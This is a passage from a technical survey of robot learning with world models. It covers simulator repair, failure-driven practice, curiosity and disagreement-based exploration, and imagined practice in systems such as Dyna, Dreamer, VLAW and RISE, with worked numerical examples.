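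The running record resets to zero at each attempt, so the robot would have to rediscover a worn gripper every time. The method therefore falls short of self-improvement, as does Rapid Motor Adaptation. *FBFM* (2026) also falls short, because it feeds new camera frames into a video predictor while the predictor is still computing its prediction, but keeps the predictor's weights fixed.

### Editing the simulator

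A repair that persists can help every later attempt, or harm them all if it is mistaken. In *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs software, makes the repairs. It first builds a rough physics simulator from a picture of the workspace. It then practises there on tasks it invents and develops a library of routines for seeing and moving. A program using the library controls the real robot for one attempt, and the system runs the same program in the simulator.

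If the simulated result differs in a way that matters, the coding agent edits the simulator and replays the program until the behaviour matches. It then writes several hypotheses about what is wrong with the library, each with a prediction about what a repair would improve. It makes four repaired versions of the library, tries them in the corrected simulator, and chooses one for the next real attempt. The edits to the simulator stay in place.

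A simulator written as code can represent friction, mass and camera position separately, so the agent could add a sticky patch and leave the rest of the table alone. But the agent could also reproduce the short slide by making the block heavier. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a single real attempt "may support several explanations for what should change". The coding agent judges whether the simulator matches well enough, without a numerical threshold.

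After five real attempts per task, taking about 10 minutes, the robot succeeded in 26 of 30 tests: 10 of 10 at putting plates in a box, 8 of 10 at folding a towel, and 8 of 10 at scanning and stowing two objects. None of the four rival methods succeeded more than three times in total. A person reset the scene between attempts.

These are impressive results for so little robot time, but they don't show how much the repairs to the simulator contributed. Hu and colleagues compared variants in a second, independently built simulator, which stood in for the real world and whose code the coding agent could not inspect. Across seven barcode-scanning tasks, the full method succeeded 85% of the time. A version that revised the library directly after each attempt reached 58%, but it dropped the replay, the hypotheses and the simulated tests together. No version kept the hypotheses and tests while leaving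 the simulator uncorrected. Replacing the broad practice at the start with practice on a fixed target had a larger effect, reducing success to 24%.

The comparisons more clearly support considering several explanations. Success over the seven tasks fell to 78% when the agent could propose only one repair after each attempt, and to 72% when it skipped the written hypotheses. The one-repair limit had the largest effect on a flattened prism that lay against a wall with its barcode face down. The robot scanned and stowed it in 19 of 25 tests with four candidate repairs, but in only 5 of 25 with one.

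### Rebuilding the scene of a failure

*F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses failures to decide what a robot should practise. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, examines the video of a failed attempt and identifies the earliest mistake and the features of the scene that seem responsible. Software then rebuilds the scene in a simulator and creates many versions of it, varying those features and holding the others fixed. In these scenes, the policy trains on adapted demonstrations and practises by reinforcement learning before it returns to the real robot. This kind of feedback is central to Dong and colleagues' proposed route from virtual to physical agents, in which real experience makes the virtual environment more realistic.

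If the block stuck on juice, a good diagnosis would lead to practice with different amounts of friction around that spot. Misdiagnosing the cause as the block's weight would lead to practice with many weights, all on a clean table. The policy might still improve a little, since a heavy block and a sticky patch both need harder pushes, but it would have no chance to learn that the right push depends on where the block is.

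On four real tasks, tested under the conditions that had caused failures, the success rate rose from 26% to 90%. An hour of human demonstrations under those conditions raised it to 71%, and varying the scenes broadly instead of following the diagnoses raised it to 77.5%. The diagnoses therefore account for about 10 extra successes in 80 attempts, a useful gain but much smaller than the overall improvement.

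Yu and colleagues call these test conditions "out-of-distribution" because the original demonstrations didn't cover them, but the final policy had trained on reconstructions of the same kinds of failure. Its 90% result shows that the method can correct known weaknesses, but is weaker evidence of how the policy would handle a change the robot had never encountered.

The rebuilt scenes are also only approximate. The team trained 24 policies on different tasks and amounts of data, then compared each policy's success in simulation with its success on the real robot. The correlation was 0.76, which is high enough for the scenes to be useful for practice but too low for them to replace real tests. In a test of repeated rounds, success at stacking bowls rose from 30% to 80%, then to 90% and 95%. The last gain was one more success in 20 attempts. Success at picking fruit rose from 40% to 100% in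 the first round and stayed there.

### Hypotheses in words

A repair can also be a written rule. *PhysMem* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) connects a robot to a vision-language model that chooses what to do, while separate software carries out the movements. The model's weights stay fixed, but a store of written rules changes, and the system adds these rules to the model's instructions before each decision.

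The system records the situation, action and result of each attempt. It then groups similar experiences and prompts a model to propose rules of three types: avoid an action in a certain situation, prefer an action in a certain situation, or do one action before another. A rule such as "push harder when the block is on the left" limits the correction to one location, which the single number k could not do. Rules can refer only to what was recorded, so this rule requires a record of the block's position, and a rule about a spill would require a record of the spill.

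New rules begin as hypotheses, each with a confidence score. The system updates the score using only attempts in which the robot took the action concerned, so a good rule doesn't lose credit because some unrelated step failed. With α as the learning rate, the published update is:

confidence ← confidence + α × (share of those attempts that succeeded)

A hypothesis becomes an established principle when its confidence reaches about 0.8 and at least three experiences support it. The system discards a hypothesis when its confidence is low and at least two experiences contradict it. The printed formula for updating confidence is evidently incomplete. It can only raise confidence, because the share of successes can't be negative, so some further rule must lower confidence when experiences contradict a hypothesis.

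Li and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated task in which bricks fit only if the robot inserts them in the right order. At medium difficulty, the planner succeeded 53% of the time with no memory and 76% with the full system. When it received only the most similar past experiences, with no rules drawn from them, its success rate fell to 23%. With rules that had not been checked first, the rate was 64%. A remembered result can evidently mislead a robot when the new situation differs in some detail, just as one push on the sticky patch can mislead a model that generalizes from it.

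Their ball-pushing task is closer to the block example, because friction and bounce vary across the real workspace. Over a session, the robot's score reached 14.7 with memory and 0.7 without. With different balls, the robot succeeded 1 time in 10 whether it used only the principles learned with the old ball or started afresh. It succeeded 4 times in 10 when it started with the old principles and continued learning. But in stone stacking, the old principles alone raised successes from 4 to 8 in 10. These are small samples, but it makes sense that "put the largest stone at the bottom" would carry over to new stones better than a rule about how far one ball rolls would carry over to other balls.

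The benefit also depended on which model wrote the hypotheses. On the medium brick task, memory added 23 percentage points for the strongest of four models and only 5 for one of the others. Li and colleagues suggest that the system mainly brings out what the model already knows. If so, its repairs are limited to causes the model can think of. They also note that sentences describe discrete rules well but are poor at representing continuous quantities such as forces and trajectories.

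### What a prediction error cannot show

All these methods need to determine whether an error is worth learning from. Suppose k = 0.7 is exactly right on average, but small irregularities change how far the block slides each time. No adjustment to k can predict the next irregularity. If the model keeps updating k with a step size of 0.5, k shifts toward the latest result each time, and the mean squared error becomes a third larger than if k had stayed at 0.7. Past errors were also of limited value in experiments by An and colleagues when the disturbance was sensor noise. Using them improved prediction by 7%, the smallest gain among five types of disturbance.

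Repeating the same push helps to distinguish noise from errors in the model. If the results cluster around 7 cm when the model predicts 10, the model is wrong. If they scatter around 10, the model may be as good as it can be. But results can also look random because the model leaves out a relevant variable. For example, if the arm sometimes hits the block off-centre, the variation will look like noise under a model that doesn't represent the point of contact, even though a better model could predict it.

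A common way to estimate ignorance is to train several models on the same data and compare their predictions. Wang and colleagues point to PETS, an earlier method that plans with a group of models, each of which predicts a range of outcomes. The outcome is probably noisy if every model predicts the same wide range, but the models probably lack data if their ranges differ. Bongard's team used disagreement between its candidate bodies as a similar measure. Its correlation with the actual error was 0.43 over 30 runs, so it was informative but far from reliable. Disagreement fails most seriously as a measure when all the models leave out the same thing, because they may then agree on a wrong prediction.

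A faulty sensor poses a different problem, because the robot uses the same sensor to check its predictions. Suppose the table is clean but the camera's settings have changed, so that a slide of 10 cm looks like 7 cm. The model lowers k to 0.7 and its prediction errors disappear. This may cause no trouble if the camera also measures the distance to the target. A target 10 cm away appears to be 7 cm away, so the model calls for a push of 10 and the block reaches the target. But if a person types an instruction to move the block 10 cm, the model calls for a push of 14.3. The block goes more than 4 cm too far, but the camera measures the slide as 10 cm, so the robot detects no error.

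F4R's diagnoses suggest that this confusion is a practical problem. Yu and colleagues had people label the cause and stage of failure in 80 recorded attempts. The vision-language model's diagnoses matched both labels in 69 cases, and a second try raised the total to 74. The remaining six cases are a small number, but in all of them the images had changed for reasons unrelated to the objects. The camera's viewpoint had shifted slightly in four, and the lighting had changed in two.

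The robot can narrow down the cause by checking one sensor against another. If the joint sensors indicate that the arm's tip moved 10 cm and the camera shows it moving 7 cm, friction on the table can't explain the difference. Either the camera or the model of the arm is wrong. A mark painted at a known place on the table can help tell which, because its position in the image will change if the camera has shifted but not if the arm is bent, provided nobody has moved the table.

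## Choosing what to try next

An agent can correct its world model only after it observes an error, and its own actions determine which errors it observes. For example, a robot can find a sticky patch on a surface only by pushing something across it. If the agent only repeats what has worked, its data become less and less varied, and errors elsewhere in its world model go uncorrected.

Suppose the arm can push a block from the left, which works 60% of the time, or from behind, which works 80% of the time. It tries each twice. The left push works once, and the push from behind fails both times, which will happen 4% of the time. If the policy always picks the option with the better record, the arm will push from the left forever. A thousand more attempts will make its estimate for left pushes very accurate but leave its estimate for the push from behind at zero.

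An occasional random choice would fix this example. But random choices rarely lead to a place that takes a long series of moves to reach. If the arm has four moves to choose from at each step, and only one sequence of ten moves gets a block into the far corner, random moves will succeed about once in a million attempts.

World models need wider experience than policies do. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Verifier*, point out that a world model has to predict the results of bad actions as well as good ones, because a policy in training will try both. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, tested world models trained on human-collected data, which consisted mostly of successes. They gave the models the actions from real attempts, including failed ones, and compared the predicted video with the real one. The models' most common mistake was to show a failed attempt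 succeeding.

### Rewarding surprise

One remedy is to give the agent extra reward for surprises. If f(s, a) is the state that the world model predicts after action *a* in state *s*, and s′ is the state that actually follows, then:

reward = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖²

A curiosity reward draws the agent to places where its model predicts poorly. The model then trains on the new data, its prediction error falls, and the agent moves on.

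Rewarding an agent for its prediction error fails when training cannot reduce that error. The usual thought experiment is a television that switches to a random picture whenever the agent takes a certain action. The agent can never learn to predict the next picture, so it can maximise its reward by watching television, although, as *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) notes, it gains no useful information there. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this in a simulated maze. The television drastically slowed learning, though in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to collect the maze's reward consistently.

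They add that a model too simple to represent the cause of an event, or a camera that cannot capture that cause, has the same effect as true randomness in the environment. A curiosity-driven arm whose world model leaves out the point of contact might therefore keep making off-centre pushes indefinitely.

Some methods predict only the features of the scene that the agent can influence, so they ignore a television that changes by itself. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how this fails once the agent holds the remote control. Robots often face a similar problem because their own actions can have unpredictable results. For example, an arm that drops a block on its corner makes it tumble, but may have no way to predict which side will end up on top.

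The oldest remedy, from Schmidhuber's 1991 work, rewards the fall in error instead of the error:

reward = error before the update − error after the update

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests a reward of this kind in a grid of 900 cells, half of which show 200 fresh coin flips on every visit. A model's best prediction in those cells is 0.5 for every flip, which leaves an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, however long it trains. Once the model reaches that minimum, its predictions there can't get better, so there is no improvement left to reward. In practice, improvement is hard to measure because it is a small difference between two noisy measurements.

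### Rewarding disagreement

Another remedy is to use the disagreement among several models as the reward. With N models and an average prediction f̄:

disagreement = (1/N) × Σ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

Deepak Pathak, Dhiraj Gandhi and Abhinav Gupta proposed using this disagreement as an exploration reward in 2019. A year later, Plan2Explore moved the calculation into the world model. The agent trains its exploration policy on imagined attempts, with the expected disagreement as the reward, so it can seek out places it has never visited. A curiosity reward based on real errors is available only after the agent has visited a place.

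A small calculation shows why noise causes less trouble. Suppose the arm can press a button that lights a lamp at random half the time, or push a block that always moves. Three models estimate the chance of each event, starting from guesses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and each gives its first guess the weight of two observations. After 18 presses, nine of which light the lamp, their estimates for the lamp are 0.47, 0.50 and 0.53. After 18 pushes, their estimates for the block are 0.92, 0.95 and 0.98. The table gives the expected squared error, averaged over the three models, and their disagreement.

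| Tries of each action | Error, lamp | Error, block | Disagreement, lamp | Disagreement, block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 18 | 0.251 | 0.003 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 198 | 0.250 | 0.00003 | 0.000006 | 0.000006 |

After 18 tries, an agent that seeks errors gets about 80 times as much reward from the lamp as from the block, and the ratio keeps growing. An agent that seeks disagreement gets almost no reward from either. It would get a hundred times more from an action it has never tried, which has a disagreement of 0.06.

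The four-legged robot that modelled its own body chose its movements in much the same way. But Liu and colleagues argue that such estimates share the world model's weaknesses, so they work best in familiar situations, where more data adds little, and worst in unfamiliar ones, where the agent most needs guidance.

### Using video to find the gaps

Their own system, World Action Verifier, brings in knowledge from outside the world model. A network learns from a large collection of videos without recorded actions to propose plausible next states for a scene. A second network, the *inverse model*, infers which action would lead from the present state to the proposed one. The world model then predicts the result of that action. If the prediction is far from the proposed state, at least one of the networks is wrong. The system executes the action with the largest mismatch and retrains the world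 model and the inverse model on the result.

For example, the videos might include blocks toppling over. The first network proposes a toppled block, and the inverse model outputs a push near the top. The world model, which was trained only on low pushes, predicts that the block will slide without tipping over. The arm therefore tries the high push.

The method relies on the inverse model being easier to learn than the world model. Liu and colleagues analyse a simplified linear case. Let S be the number of quantities that describe the scene, A the number that describe an action, and Z the number that the inverse model needs to look at. With plentiful data, equal noise, and action errors that carry over into the state without growing:

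world model's error / inverse model's error ≥ (S + A)/(2Z) × S/A

If a scene has 40 quantities, an action has two, and the inverse model needs four, the ratio is at least 105. The advantage depends on the action clearly changing a few features, which a gripper's movement usually does but a slight change in grip force may not.

World Action Verifier compared selection rules in a small grid world, starting with a model trained on 200 transitions and using each rule to add 100 more per round. Its own rule and one given the true errors in advance produced the most accurate models. Random selection seldom found the rare transitions in which the agent handled an object. The rule based on learning progress kept choosing transitions that the model already predicted well, and the one based on uncertainty was slow to start. Across nine simulated tasks, including six with robot arms, World Action Verifier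 needed about half as much data as the alternatives. Policies refined in the resulting world models also performed about 22% better.

The experiments leave two doubts about using the method on a robot. The selection rules chose among recordings that already existed, so the tests do not show whether a robot could get itself into the situations it needs to learn about. The noisy TV may also still be a problem, because if the videos show the lamp both on and off, the first network can always propose a state that the world model fails to predict. Some experiments included floor tiles that changed colour at random, and the inverse model coped with them much better than the world model did. But those experiments tested only the accuracy of the two models, not the selection rule.

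### Learning from play

PlayWorld gathers varied data on a real robot without estimating the world model's errors. A vision-language model proposes a task based on what is on the table, such as stacking one object on another, and a VLA attempts it. The proposals deliberately vary the verbs and object descriptions, because small changes in wording often make the VLA behave quite differently. This sensitivity is normally a weakness, but here it provides data on missed grasps, slips and collisions that a human demonstrator would avoid.

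Yin and colleagues compared a model trained on six hours of robot play with one trained on six hours of demonstrations. They tested both on more than 500 clips from over 20 policies, using a standard measure of how different a predicted image looks from the real one. The model trained on play was only about 2% better for successful attempts, but between 8% and 18% better for missed grasps, slides, slips, deformations and collisions. Extending the play to 30 hours improved predictions in every category except collisions, where they got slightly worse. Training on a wider range of objects also improved predictions for objects that weren't in the training data.

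But more variety is not always better. Yin and colleagues also had a person operate the robot and play freely with the objects. The model trained on this data beat the demonstration-trained one on most kinds of failure, but its videos were often blurry, and it was the worst of the models at predicting how often 18 policies would succeed. The predictions of the model trained on robot play, by comparison, had a correlation of 0.88 with the real success rates. Yin and colleagues suggest that variety can hurt when it does not resemble what policies do. A robot's own clumsy attempts may therefore be more useful than a person's inventive ones, because the policies it trains later will be clumsy in similar ways.

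Thirty hours of play still contain a lot of repetition, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their system is not designed to be efficient. Agents could choose the interactions that a world model lacks, but Dong and colleagues describe this in their survey as "a possibility rather than practice". World Action Verifier chooses such interactions from recordings, and PlayWorld collects data on a real arm, but neither system does both.

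### Experiments that separate hypotheses

An agent may also need to learn which of several changes to its own software would help. Song, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedRSI*, keep the VLA fixed and improve the code and skills around it. Their system maintains a list of hypotheses, each a proposed change, and counts the experiments that support or contradict each one. From these counts it calculates *q*, the probability that the change helps more often than not. Its uncertainty about a hypothesis, in bits, is:

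h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

This is 1 when q is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. The system adds up the uncertainty over all hypotheses and ranks the possible experiments by:

score = expected fall in total uncertainty / cost of the experiment

Suppose one hypothesis has one result for it and one against, while another has five for it and none against. If all support rates were equally likely before any tests, testing the first hypothesis again removes about 0.10 bits of uncertainty on average, while testing the second again removes about 0.01. The first test is worth running even if it takes eight times the resources of the second.

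This rule has a mild version of the noisy TV problem. Suppose a change helps exactly half the time and has helped in nine of 18 tests so far. Its uncertainty is still a full bit. One more test would remove about 0.02 bits, twice as much as another test of the hypothesis that has held in all five of its tests, even though there is nothing useful left to learn about the change. The expected gain shrinks with each repetition, though, and Song and colleagues also cap the number of tests per hypothesis.

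The hardest part of RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks, required the system to combine familiar skills into tasks absent from the VLA's training. It succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 40.1% for the best competing system. The systems also differ in how they store experience and combine code with skills, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how experiments were chosen. The experiments that Song and colleagues call physical also took place in a simulator. The finished system then succeeded in 71.3% of tests on a real robot without further learning, but the robot did not choose any of its own experiments.

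The simulator also mattered because it can restore a starting state exactly, as often as necessary, whereas on a real table somebody has to put the blocks back. The system needs identical starting states to separate the effects of a code change and a skill change, because it tests each alone and then both together.

### Practising what still fails

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, let a real arm choose its own practice. Their system, FIND, has a fixed list of eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging a mug on a stand and taking it off. After each attempt, a vision-language model looks at the table and works out which tasks are now possible. If *p* is a task's success rate over its last 20 attempts, then the task's weight is:

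w = max(ε, 1 − p)

The small constant ε ensures that the system still sometimes practices mastered tasks, so it can detect if the policy gets worse at them. The chance of choosing a possible task is its weight divided by the total weight of all possible tasks. Three tasks with success rates of 90%, 70% and 40% would get about 10%, 30% and 60% of the practice.

Human-judged success across the eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%, averaged over five runs. Improvement was much slower without the weighting. This is fairly direct evidence that choosing what to practise helps on a real robot, at least when engineers have provided a sensible list to choose from.

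The list matters because the rule gives more practice to tasks the robot fails more often, even if it can't learn them. An impossible task alongside three tasks with 90% success rates would get about 77% of the practice indefinitely. Fang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the original VLA already has some ability at every task. A robot that invented its own tasks would need to distinguish difficult tasks from impossible ones, and recent improvement would be a better guide than the failure rate.

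### Resets, wear and damage

Fang and colleagues designed FIND largely to avoid *resets*, which restore a scene between attempts. Resets are expensive when people do them. Dong and colleagues also warn that if a reset fails unnoticed, the next attempt starts from the wrong conditions and its result is mislabeled in the data. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents write the reset routine before training begins. HALTER, another system that Dong and colleagues review, records how the objects are arranged before an attempt and plans a series of learned skills to restore that arrangement. Prepared code takes less compute to run, but planning handles unanticipated scenes better.

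MEDAL++, which Archit Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains two policies together, alternating between one that does the task and one that undoes it. The second earns reward for returning the scene to states like those in the demonstrations, so each policy finishes roughly where the other can begin. If the arm pushes a block to a target, for example, the second policy moves the block back to a position like those in the demonstrations.

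FIND can continue from any scene where some task on the list can start, so it doesn't need to return to a particular state. Fang and colleagues argue that undoing an arbitrary mess can be harder than the original task, and that a robot able to do it may already have much of the ability it is supposed to be learning.

Even so, in a six-hour run of 456 attempts, a person had to step in 30 times, and the longest stretch without help lasted 48 minutes. Twenty-one interventions followed a drop that left an object in an awkward position, seven involved objects that the robot could not easily separate, and two involved objects out of reach. The VLA's training data covered most of these scenes poorly. When a person tidies up such a scene, the robot loses a chance to practise recovering from it, so the data remain sparse where recovery is hardest. PlayWorld's robot could run unattended for up to eight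 hours, but play is less demanding because it can use almost any arrangement of objects within reach.

Each attempt wears the robot slightly. The FIND run averaged 76 attempts an hour, which would be more than 1,800 in a day of continuous practice. The robot itself changes over such a period, as Luo and colleagues observed of grippers and calibration. A selection rule that favours difficult contact may wear out the gripper sooner. It also makes late attempts hard to compare with early ones, because both the policy and the hardware have changed.

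A reset cannot undo serious damage, and *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) notes that some physical errors are irreversible. Exploration rules can make such errors more likely. If the arm has never pushed a glass off the table, its models may predict different outcomes, and a rule that favors disagreement between models would then favor the push. Dividing by cost, as Song and colleagues do, helps only if the cost includes the damage. Their cost covers time, simulator steps, computing and resets.

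Robots therefore need limits that override the selection rule. PlayWorld restricts how far each joint can move, and when an object drifts towards the edge of the robot's reach, the vision-language model prompts the VLA to bring it back. These precautions made overnight practice feasible, but they also mean the data lacks examples of objects leaving the workspace. Simulators or recordings of other robots' accidents could supply some of those examples more safely.

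## Learning from imagined experience

A world model lets a robot learn more from each real attempt. The attempt improves the model, and the robot then practises inside it, where dropping a glass wastes only computing time. This has worked in games and on a few real robots. Several robot systems published in 2026 report large gains from imagined practice, but their experiments often don't show how much of the gain came from that practice and how much from extra real data.

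### Dyna

Sutton's Dyna shows the idea in its simplest form. In the best-known version, the agent keeps a table of values, where Q(s, a) estimates the future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. It repeats five steps:

1. Choose an action, usually the one with the highest value and occasionally a random one.
2. Take the action, and observe the reward *r* and the next state s′.
3. Use the result to update Q(s, a).
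4. Record the result in the world model.
5. Pick a state and action from past experience, look up what the model predicts, and update the value as though it had just happened. Do this *n* times before acting again.

Steps 3 and 5 use the same rule, in which α is the step size and γ discounts later rewards:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in s′) − Q(s, a)]

Suppose a block is five pushes away from its target, and only the final push earns a reward, of 1. All values start at zero, α is 1 and γ is 0.9. During the first successful attempt, only the fifth push gains value, because the other four lead to positions where no push has any value yet. On the second attempt, the fourth push gets a value of 0.9, since it leads to a position where the best push is worth 1. Value spreads back by one push per attempt, so it reaches the first push only on the fifth attempt.

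Step 5 can carry value back to the first push after a single real attempt, because the model already contains all five pushes. If each imagined update picks one of them at random, this takes 20 updates on average. A computer does that in a fraction of a second, while four more real attempts might take a robot several minutes.

In this example, the model only replays what happened. A neural network can also predict the results of pushes the arm has never made, so the agent can practise far more than it has experienced. Some of those predictions will be wrong, and the agent can't find out which through more imagined practice, so it has to keep acting in the world.

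### The Dreamer design

A table doesn't work for a robot with a camera, because the robot almost never sees exactly the same image twice. The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, use neural networks instead. An encoder compresses each image, together with a memory of earlier ones, into a list of numbers called the compact state. The world model takes a compact state and an action, then predicts the next compact state and the reward. It learns by comparing its predictions with recorded attempts. The compact state must also contain enough information to reconstruct the image.

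The agent then practises from compact states in the recorded data. The policy chooses actions, and the world model predicts their consequences for about 15 steps. The model doesn't have to generate images, so it can run many imagined attempts at once. A value function learns to predict the rewards, and the policy learns to choose actions with better predicted results. The updated policy then acts in the real environment, its attempts are added to the data, and the cycle repeats.

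Fifteen steps may be far too few to finish a task, so the value function has to estimate the rest. For *H* imagined steps, the simplest estimate is:

return = r(1) + γ r(2) + … + γ^(H−1) r(H) + γ^H × V(state after H steps)

Suppose one imagined sequence of pushes earns no reward in 15 steps but leaves the block where the value function V is 0.8. With γ = 0.99, its estimated return is 0.69. Another sequence also earns no reward but leaves the block where V is 0.5, so its estimated return is 0.43. Training makes the policy more likely to choose the first sequence, even though neither got the block to the target. Dreamer combines estimates over several sequence lengths. Shorter sequences give the world model's errors less time to build up, but they make the policy depend more on the value function.

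In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested which information shapes the compact state. One variant stopped the reward and value predictions from influencing it, and another stopped the image reconstruction from doing so. The agent depended mostly on the reconstruction. This is useful for robots, whose early attempts mostly fail, because an attempt that earns no reward still teaches the model what happens when the arm moves.

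### From a walking robot to Minecraft

*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) ran this loop on robots, without a simulator. A four-legged robot that started on its back learned to roll over, stand up and walk in one hour. A model-free method learned only to roll over in that time. Two robot arms learned to pick up and place objects in 8 to 10 hours, using camera images and only occasional rewards.

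After the first hour of training, the team started pushing the four-legged robot. Within 10 minutes, it learned to withstand light pushes and to get back on its feet quickly after hard ones. This is direct evidence that a loop can help a physical robot cope with something new. But the robot kept training while the team pushed it, so the result shows how quickly it adapted but gives little evidence of how well the policy from the first hour would have handled the pushes without further training.

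Games allow much longer training. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues introduced DreamerV3 in 2023 (published in *Nature* in 2025) and tested it in Minecraft. Each game takes place in a new, randomly generated world, and experienced players need about 20 minutes to obtain a diamond. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to obtain one from scratch, without human data or a specially designed sequence of easier tasks. Every agent they trained found diamonds within 100 million steps. At the game's usual 20 steps per second, that is about 58 days of play, and a robot arm would need repairs in that time.

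DayDreamer and DreamerV3 learn in a loop, in which each improved policy collects new data for the world model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which trains on a fixed data set without playing Minecraft. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game this way, and it substantially outperformed VPT, an earlier offline agent from OpenAI, with a hundredth of the data.

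Dreamer 4 also beat policies that simply imitated the recordings, including one built on its own world model's internal representations. Because those two agents shared the same data and much of the same learned knowledge, the result is good evidence that imagined practice helps. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap conclude that the practice made the policy more robust. The agent faced unfamiliar terrain in every game, but the rules never changed, and an agent can't discover a change in the rules from a fixed data set.

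### VLAW: 50 real attempts and 500 imagined ones

Most of the 2026 robot systems start with a VLA that can already do the task some of the time. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee et al., 2026) started with π0.5, fine-tuned on 25 demonstrations for each of five kinds of task: stacking blocks, wiping a whiteboard, opening a book, scooping snacks into a bowl and drawing a circle. Its world model, Ctrl-World, takes camera images and a series of actions and generates video of the result. Ctrl-World had already been trained on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings.

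In each round, the real arm makes 50 attempts at each kind of task, and the team labels them as successes or failures. The world model then trains on all the attempts so far, mixed with the DROID recordings to keep it from specialising too narrowly. Training on the failures makes it less likely to show success where the real attempt would fail. Next, the policy makes 500 imagined attempts per task, starting from real images. A vision-language model, fine-tuned on the labels from the first round, keeps an imagined attempt only if it estimates the probability of success to be above 0.8. Finally, the policy trains to imitate the successful attempts, both real and imagined.

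The world model thus lets the policy learn from situations where it failed, which plain imitation can't do. In one real attempt, the arm failed to grasp the scoop. The policy then made 15 different imagined attempts from the same starting image and could learn from the successful ones.

Guo and colleagues relate this to reinforcement learning. The best policy that stays reasonably close to the old one favours each action according to its *advantage*, which is how much better it is than the old policy's average:

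new probability ∝ old probability × exp(advantage / β)

A larger β keeps the new policy closer to the old one. A large penalty on failures shrinks their weight towards zero, which is roughly the same as discarding them and imitating the successes.

They compared VLAW with *filtered imitation*, which used the same number of real attempts but trained only on the successful ones. The table gives success rates after two rounds, measured over 50 test attempts per task.

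| Task | Before | Filtered imitation | VLAW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stacking | 62% | 88% | 92% |
| Wiping | 46% | 76% | 86% |
| Opening a book | 56% | 82% | 86% |
| Scooping | 44% | 74% | 92% |
| Drawing | 22% | 56% | 78% |
| Average | 46.0% | 75.2% | 86.8% |

Of the total gain of about 41 percentage points, filtered imitation achieved 29 without a world model. VLAW's additional 12 points are still valuable. After one round, it had reached 74.4%, almost exactly where filtered imitation stood after two, so the imagined attempts saved about 250 real ones. Nearly all the benefit came from wiping, scooping and drawing. On the other two tasks, VLAW was ahead by only two successes in 50. (A later attempt to reproduce VLAW comes up in the section "How policies exploit errors in the world model".)

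The comparison controls for the number of real attempts, but it doesn't show which part of VLAW produced the extra 12 points. Filtered imitation learned nothing from failures, so a model-free method that used them might have closed some of the gap. Halving the number of imagined attempts lowered success on the drawing task, which suggests that their quantity mattered. Guo and colleagues did not test a version that kept the first round's world model in the second round, so it is unclear whether the policy benefited from the model's second update, even though improving the policy and the world model together is the method's central idea.

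### RISE: practice in a frozen world model

In *RISE*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared their system with a method that learns from failures. They started with π0.5 and trained a two-armed robot to sort bricks from a moving conveyor belt, pack a backpack, and close a box with a cup inside. For each task, they had about 2,300 to 3,100 demonstrations and 500 to 600 real attempts by the policy. Box closing also had 540 human corrections.

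The system trains its policy on this data first, then improves it in imagination. From a recorded image, the policy proposes 50 actions, about 1.7 seconds of movement. A video model predicts what three cameras would see, and a value function scores the progress in each predicted frame. If V is that score, o(t) the starting image and ô(t+k) the *k*th of *H* predicted images, then:

advantage = (1/H) × Σ V(ô(t+k)) − V(o(t))

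Suppose the arm is holding a blue brick and the starting score is 0.50. If it moves towards the blue bin and the predicted scores average 0.58, the advantage is the difference, 0.08. Moving towards the yellow bin might give an average of 0.41, for an advantage of −0.09. The system sorts advantages into ten levels, and the policy learns to produce each action when given its level as an extra input. On the real robot, the policy always receives the highest level, so it can learn from bad actions without copying them. This technique comes from RECAP, a method for learning from real attempts.

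The scores also remove the need to imagine a whole task. RISE continues from its predicted images at most once, so an imagined sequence lasts about 3.3 seconds, whereas VLAW's can last 20 seconds. But this makes RISE depend on how well the value function measures progress. Yang and colleagues first trained it to estimate how much of a demonstration had elapsed, which gives a smooth score but easily misses a slipped grasp. They then added a second objective based on whether each attempt eventually succeeded. Without the second objective, success at brick sorting fell from 70% to 35%.

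On the real robot, 20 attempts per task gave these results:

| Method | Brick sorting | Backpack | Box closing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5, demonstrations only | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| RECAP | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| RISE | 85% | 85% | 95% |

The comparison with RECAP is unusually informative because both methods used the same task data and RISE's first stage of training. Longer training doesn't explain the difference either, since RISE made its gain at brick sorting in about 9,000 steps, while RECAP stayed between 30% and 50% even with 50,000 extra steps.

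However, RISE had access to more data from other robots. Its video model had trained on two large collections of robot recordings, and without that training, success at brick sorting dropped to 15%. Some of the gain may therefore be knowledge from those recordings that reached the policy through the world model. That would still be a benefit of having a world model, but a different one from learning more from the same attempts.

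Yang and colleagues also tested what kind of imagined experience helped. Brick sorting succeeded 35% of the time without imagined experience, and 40% when the policy could try new actions from recorded images only. When it could also continue from the images those actions produced, success rose to 70%. This fits the argument that a policy needs practice in the situations its own actions lead to. But each variant had only 20 attempts, so the smaller differences mean little. The full system scored 70% in these tests and 85% in the main comparison.

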